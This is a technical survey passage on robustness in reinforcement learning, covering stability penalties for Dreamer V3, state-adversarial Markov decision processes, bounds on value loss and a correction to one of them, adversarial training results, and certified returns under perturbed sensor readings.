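Young and Pugeault add a penalty to Dreamer V3, whose policies had positive Lyapunov exponents on all seven of their tasks. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined runs of its learned model, which is random, so runs from the same state differ. The penalty is the variance between three such runs, in both the predicted states and the model's internal memory, summed over the imagined steps. Training with this penalty favours behaviour that keeps the runs together.

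This requires neither an expert nor a known model, but the variance measures the growth rate only indirectly. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by f and adds fresh noise of variance s². After 15 steps, the length of Dreamer's imagined runs, the variance is 32 s² for f = 1.05 and 1.3 s² for f = 0.5, so the penalty favours the stable loop. But a policy can also reduce the variance by choosing its actions less randomly or by staying in states where the model is confident. Halving s, for example, cuts the variance to a quarter without changing f. If the learned model is inaccurate, the policy may become stable in the model but remain unstable in the real system, a limitation that Young and Pugeault acknowledge.

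| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
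| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent became negative on only one task. It fell most for the standing walker, where a small error now takes about 11 steps to double instead of 4. For the walking walker, the doubling time rose from 4.3 steps to 4.9. Each figure averages three training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Young and Pugeault also tested the policies with noise added to every reading. The penalty improved the reward on four of six tasks, but the improvements did not match the changes in the exponent. The penalty lowered the exponent most on the standing walker task, where the reward under noise improved little. On the pole swing-up task, the reward improved even though the penalty raised the exponent. The penalty may therefore help partly in some way other than lowering the exponent, for instance by keeping the policy in states where errors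 reduce the reward only slightly.

### What stable policies give up

Training for stability lowered reward by at most 8% in these tests, for the running cheetah, and raised it by about that much or more in two tasks. A strict constraint can reduce reward much more, because it excludes some behaviour altogether. For example, a constrained learner cannot pass an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and then stay on that side, even if the demonstrations contain both routes. The designer also has to decide beforehand which differences are harmless, such as a walker's head start, and leave the corresponding coordinates out of the stability condition.

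If the expert's own closed loop is unstable, a learner constrained to be stable has to depart from the demonstrations, and more data will not remove the difference. This departure may be worthwhile when the expert's instability is a defect, but when the instability comes from choosing between routes, the learner loses the ability to make that choice.

The steering certificate has to cover every network whose units share one general property, so it rejects some stable policies. It also needs a model that can be written as a matrix, which for the steering policy would have 68 rows, four for the car and 64 for the network's units. A policy that reads camera images has far more units, and its closed loop includes how the image changes as the robot moves, which usually has no linear model.

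## What if the observation errors never stop or are chosen to do harm?

A closed loop that damps errors quickly can run with a bad sensor indefinitely. In the scalar example with a gain of 0.6, sensor errors of up to 0.01 at every step move the state by at most 0.012, even if an opponent chooses each error. But this bound requires a stable closed loop and a policy whose actions change gradually with the reading. Reinforcement learning has a model of harmful readings that requires neither condition and measures the damage by lost reward instead of how far the state moves.

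### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p, a reward for each step and a discount γ. The new model adds a set B(s) of permitted readings for each state s, such as all readings within 0.05 of s in every coordinate. At each step an adversary picks a reading from B(s), and the policy chooses its action based on that reading. The reward and the next state depend on the action and the true state s.

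The adversary can be a real attacker or the worst case of ordinary sensor noise. Models of partial observation don't cover such an adversary, because they fix the probability of each reading in advance, whereas the adversary responds to the policy. As *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out, the older "robust Markov decision process" is also different, because it takes the worst case over transition probabilities and still lets the policy see the true state.

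For a fixed policy in a small system, the value under the worst adversary is easy to compute. It satisfies

V(s) = min Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the minimum is over readings ŝ in B(s) and the sum is over actions a and next states s′. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the answer.

### How much value can be lost

Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a state and at any permitted reading of it. If no reward exceeds R in size, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss of value by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R δ. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. With that factor restored, the bound is

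2Rδ / (1 − γ)²

The corrected constant also follows from a side-by-side comparison of the kind that Foster and colleagues use for discrete actions. Pair a run with exact readings and a run with wrong ones so that they share as much randomness as possible. As long as both have taken the same actions, they are in the same state, and their next actions differ with probability at most δ. If they first differ at step t, the remaining rewards can differ by at most 2Rγ^t/(1 − γ) in total. Averaging over t gives a slightly sharper bound:

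2Rδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ))

For example, suppose a robot on a platform earns 1 at each step. If it steps off, it earns −1 at that step and forever after. With exact readings it never steps off, but one of the permitted wrong readings makes it step off with probability 0.1. If it gets that reading at every step and γ = 0.5, its value falls from 2 to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The original bound on the loss is only 0.6, so it fails here. The corrected bound is 0.8, and the sharper one equals the actual loss. For γ = 0.99 the error in the original bound hardly matters, because the two constants differ by 1%.

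A larger problem is that the bound is often too weak to be useful. No policy can lose more than 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this means a wrong reading must change the action probabilities by less than one percentage point. A deterministic policy with continuous actions usually has δ = 1, so Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to its actions. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a wrong reading shifts the intended action by a small distance d, δ is about 0.4 d/σ. (Their formula gives twice this, because its proof leaves out the factor ½ in the definition of total variation.) Even with σ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, δ is 0.04, four times the limit for γ = 0.99.

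### Why memory and randomness help

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy without memory is always optimal. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that this fails when an adversary controls the readings. The policy can stay where it is or move to the next state, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may report any state at any time. With γ = 0.99, the values under the worst adversary are:

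| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The first policy would earn 100 from every start if the readings were exact. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary always reports a state that triggers the wrong action. The adversary cannot exploit the coin toss.

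From state 1, the best memoryless policy stays with a probability of about 0.9 whatever the reading, and it earns 61. No memoryless policy can do better because the adversary could report the same state at every step, which would reduce any such policy to one fixed mixture of staying and moving. The last policy in the table remembers only whether it has already moved, and it earns 100.

That policy works only if the designer knows the initial state. To earn 100, a policy has to move first if it starts in state 1 but stay if it starts in state 3. If the adversary reports the same state in both cases, even a policy with unlimited memory cannot distinguish them. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use this example to prove that there may be no policy with memory that is optimal from every initial state, which settles a question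 that Zhang and colleagues had left open.

An optimal policy with memory does exist for a known distribution of initial states. Kaplowitz and colleagues approximate it by splitting each step into two moves, the adversary's report and the policy's action, which turns the problem into a type of game that existing methods can solve. Their largest tests include the Atari game Freeway with a horizon of 12 periods, whereas the robot arm in the first example had a horizon of 400.

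Some errors come from a constant fault rather than an opponent. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) considers sensors whose error probabilities differ from the expected ones in a way that does not depend on the policy's memory. For a given policy with memory, it looks for the largest such difference at which the loss of value stays within a chosen limit.

### Lost value and distance between trajectories

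Input and process stability also concerns a policy that acts on wrong readings, but it limits the distances between trajectories, including the effect of small changes in actions. It does not require discounting or bounded rewards, and neither guarantee implies the other.

Suppose a policy controls the unstable system x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) by choosing +1 or −1 at random, and wrong readings change the probability of each action by at most 0.001. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, wrong readings can lower the total discounted reward by at most 0.2, while the largest possible drop is 20. But once two runs have chosen different actions, their states are 2 apart, and the gap grows to more than 200 within 50 steps even if all later actions are identical. The effect of a small change in action grows at the same rate, so the system is not input and process stable.

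In the opposite case, the system is stable but the reward drops suddenly at a threshold. Let x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), with the policy u = 0.6 − 0.1 × (reading) and a reward of 1 up to x = 1 and −1 beyond it. With exact readings, a robot that starts at x = 1 stays there. If every reading is 0.01 too low, it drifts by less than 0.002, and small changes in its actions have similarly small effects on its position. But with γ = 0.9, its value falls from 10 to −8. A more accurate sensor would not help, because any constant error in this direction moves the robot past x = 1.

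Trajectory stability does protect the value when the reward changes gradually, as the Lipschitz bound on the Q-function assumed.

Adding noise to the robot's actions would also make the value bound apply. With σ = 0.1, the bound limits the loss from wrong readings to about 0.8, even with the cliff. However, the noise alone would put the robot over the edge about half the time, so its value would be near zero even with exact readings, and a bound on further loss would be of little use.

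### Training against wrong readings

The value bound suggests penalising the policy during training for changing its action distribution within B(s). Zhang and colleagues introduced this penalty. Andam and colleagues extend it by adjusting its weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen fraction of the return. One version, RaC-Radial, adds an estimate of how much worse the actions under attack are than the policy's usual ones.

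They tested eight methods on three simulated running and hopping tasks, with 2,328 trained adversaries per method and task. The adversaries could change each coordinate of the normalised state by up to 0.15 in HalfCheetah, 0.075 in Hopper and 0.05 in Walker2d. The table compares the original penalty with the method that had the highest worst-case return on each task.

| Task | Method | Return with exact readings | Lowest average return under attack |
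|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Original penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | Original penalty | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | Original penalty | 6,129 | 401 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The improvement on Walker2d is large, although a combination of two older penalties with fixed weights came close, with a return of 4,444. Hopper remains fragile under every method. Each figure comes from the most robust agent that Andam and colleagues found in their search, so a typical training run may do worse. A stronger adversary could also lower any of the returns.

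The limit on the loss is not guaranteed either, because the method drops some terms of the bound and estimates the bound's constants from sampled runs. The Hopper agent trained with a 20% limit but lost 43%, and the Walker2d agent trained with a 10% limit but lost 17%. These losses are not exactly comparable with the limits, because training applied the limits to discounted returns.

Andam and colleagues also derive new bounds to explain why combining penalties helps. For WocaR-RL, a method that favours actions with good worst-case returns, the new bound does not explain the benefit. Its added term equals minus the loss, so rearranging the inequality gives back the bound for the original penalty.

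### Certificates for the total reward

A trained adversary can find errors that make a policy do badly, but only a proof can rule out worse results. The most direct proof, possible for some networks, is to show by calculation, at every step, that no permitted reading would change the chosen action. If this holds throughout a run, the errors have no effect, however long they last. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the video game Pong, with errors of up to one grey level in every pixel of every frame. In Road Runner, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions. If even one action may change, the later states may change too, and the check gives no guarantee for the total reward.

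Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before choosing an action. The adversary has a budget B for the whole run, so its errors must satisfy √(Σ‖e(t)‖²) ≤ B. If the policy reaches a given return with probability p without an attack, it still reaches that return under attack with probability at least

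Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for B = σ, 0.63 for B = 2σ and 0.25 for B = 3σ. This requires no assumption about the stability of the system or the smoothness of the policy. To bound the average return, Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 games with the noise, apply the formula to every level of return, and combine the results.

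The proof is difficult because the adversary can adapt. An attack on a single image shifts the centre of the Gaussian noise without changing its shape, and standard theory compares the original and shifted distributions. During a run, however, the adversary sees how earlier noise affected the policy. It might add an error at the second step only if the noise at the first step was positive, and the combined distribution of noise and errors is then no longer a shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues first prove that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. They then prove that no adaptive adversary can push the probability lower than a simple one can by putting its whole error budget on one coordinate of the first reading, which reduces the problem to comparing two Gaussians that differ only by a shift.

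This certificate weakens when errors never stop, because an error of size e at every step uses a budget of e√H over a horizon of H steps. With e = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 after 400 steps, 0.63 after 1,600 and 0.25 after 3,600. More noise would slow the decline, but it also makes the policy play worse. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale with the length of the game, and their main Pong test ends after one point.

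*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) later improved the certified returns with a training method called CAMP. The method widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions under noise, so an error is less likely to change the choice. In one version of the pole-balancing task, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains in video games were smaller. In Pong, they were most noticeable for budgets between 11 and 64 grey levels. Even 64 is a small budget, since changing every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame by one grey level uses 84.

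In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) found that training policies to avoid risk generally raised their certified returns, especially for large budgets, but that too much caution lowered them again. Moderate caution plausibly helps because an attack shifts probability towards the policy's worst runs.

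*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tighter bounds than those of Kumar and colleagues at large budgets. A method that uses only the distribution of returns without an attack can improve on their bound only in how it handles sampling error, because if that distribution is known exactly, some environment and adversary attain the bound at every level of return at once.

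### Sensors that are accurate only near their training data

Blur or dim light can degrade a camera's images for a whole run without any adversary. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven types of image degradation that switched during simulated runs. Adapting the observations raised the return from 562 to 730, compared with 769 for clean images. On a real robot arm with motion blur or dim, noisy images, it raised the success rate from at most 10% to between 75% and 95%. These are averages for particular degradations, so they don't bound the worst case.

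A network that estimates position from images is accurate only near the positions in its training data. This makes it hard to guarantee how a system that relies on the network will behave, because the size of the errors depends on where the system goes, which in turn depends on the errors. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean et al., 2019) addresses this circular problem for systems with well-understood dynamics by designing the controller so that the system provably stays where the network is accurate. The paper describes the result as the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

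The scalar example shows how such an argument can work. Suppose the training data cover the trajectory with exact readings, and the sensor error is at most ε₀ there and grows by at most s per unit of distance from it. If no sensor error exceeds e, the deviation is at most G e, where G = k/(1 − |1.1 − k|). Suppose the deviation has stayed below some D so far. The sensor errors have then been at most ε₀ + sD, so the next deviation is at most G(ε₀ + sD). This is again no more than D if Gs < 1 and

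D = G ε₀ / (1 − G s)

With ε₀ = 0.01, s = 0.5 and a gain of k = 0.6, G is 1.2 and the deviation stays below 0.03 forever, so the assumed limit on the sensor error needs to hold only within 0.03 of the training data. With k = 2, the closed loop is stable for a sensor of fixed accuracy, but G is 20 and the argument fails, because each deviation could cause sensor errors large enough to produce a larger deviation.

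Staying near the data may still be unsafe if an obstacle is close. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) therefore uses robust barrier functions, another idea from Dean and co-authors, to choose safe actions when the exact state is uncertain.
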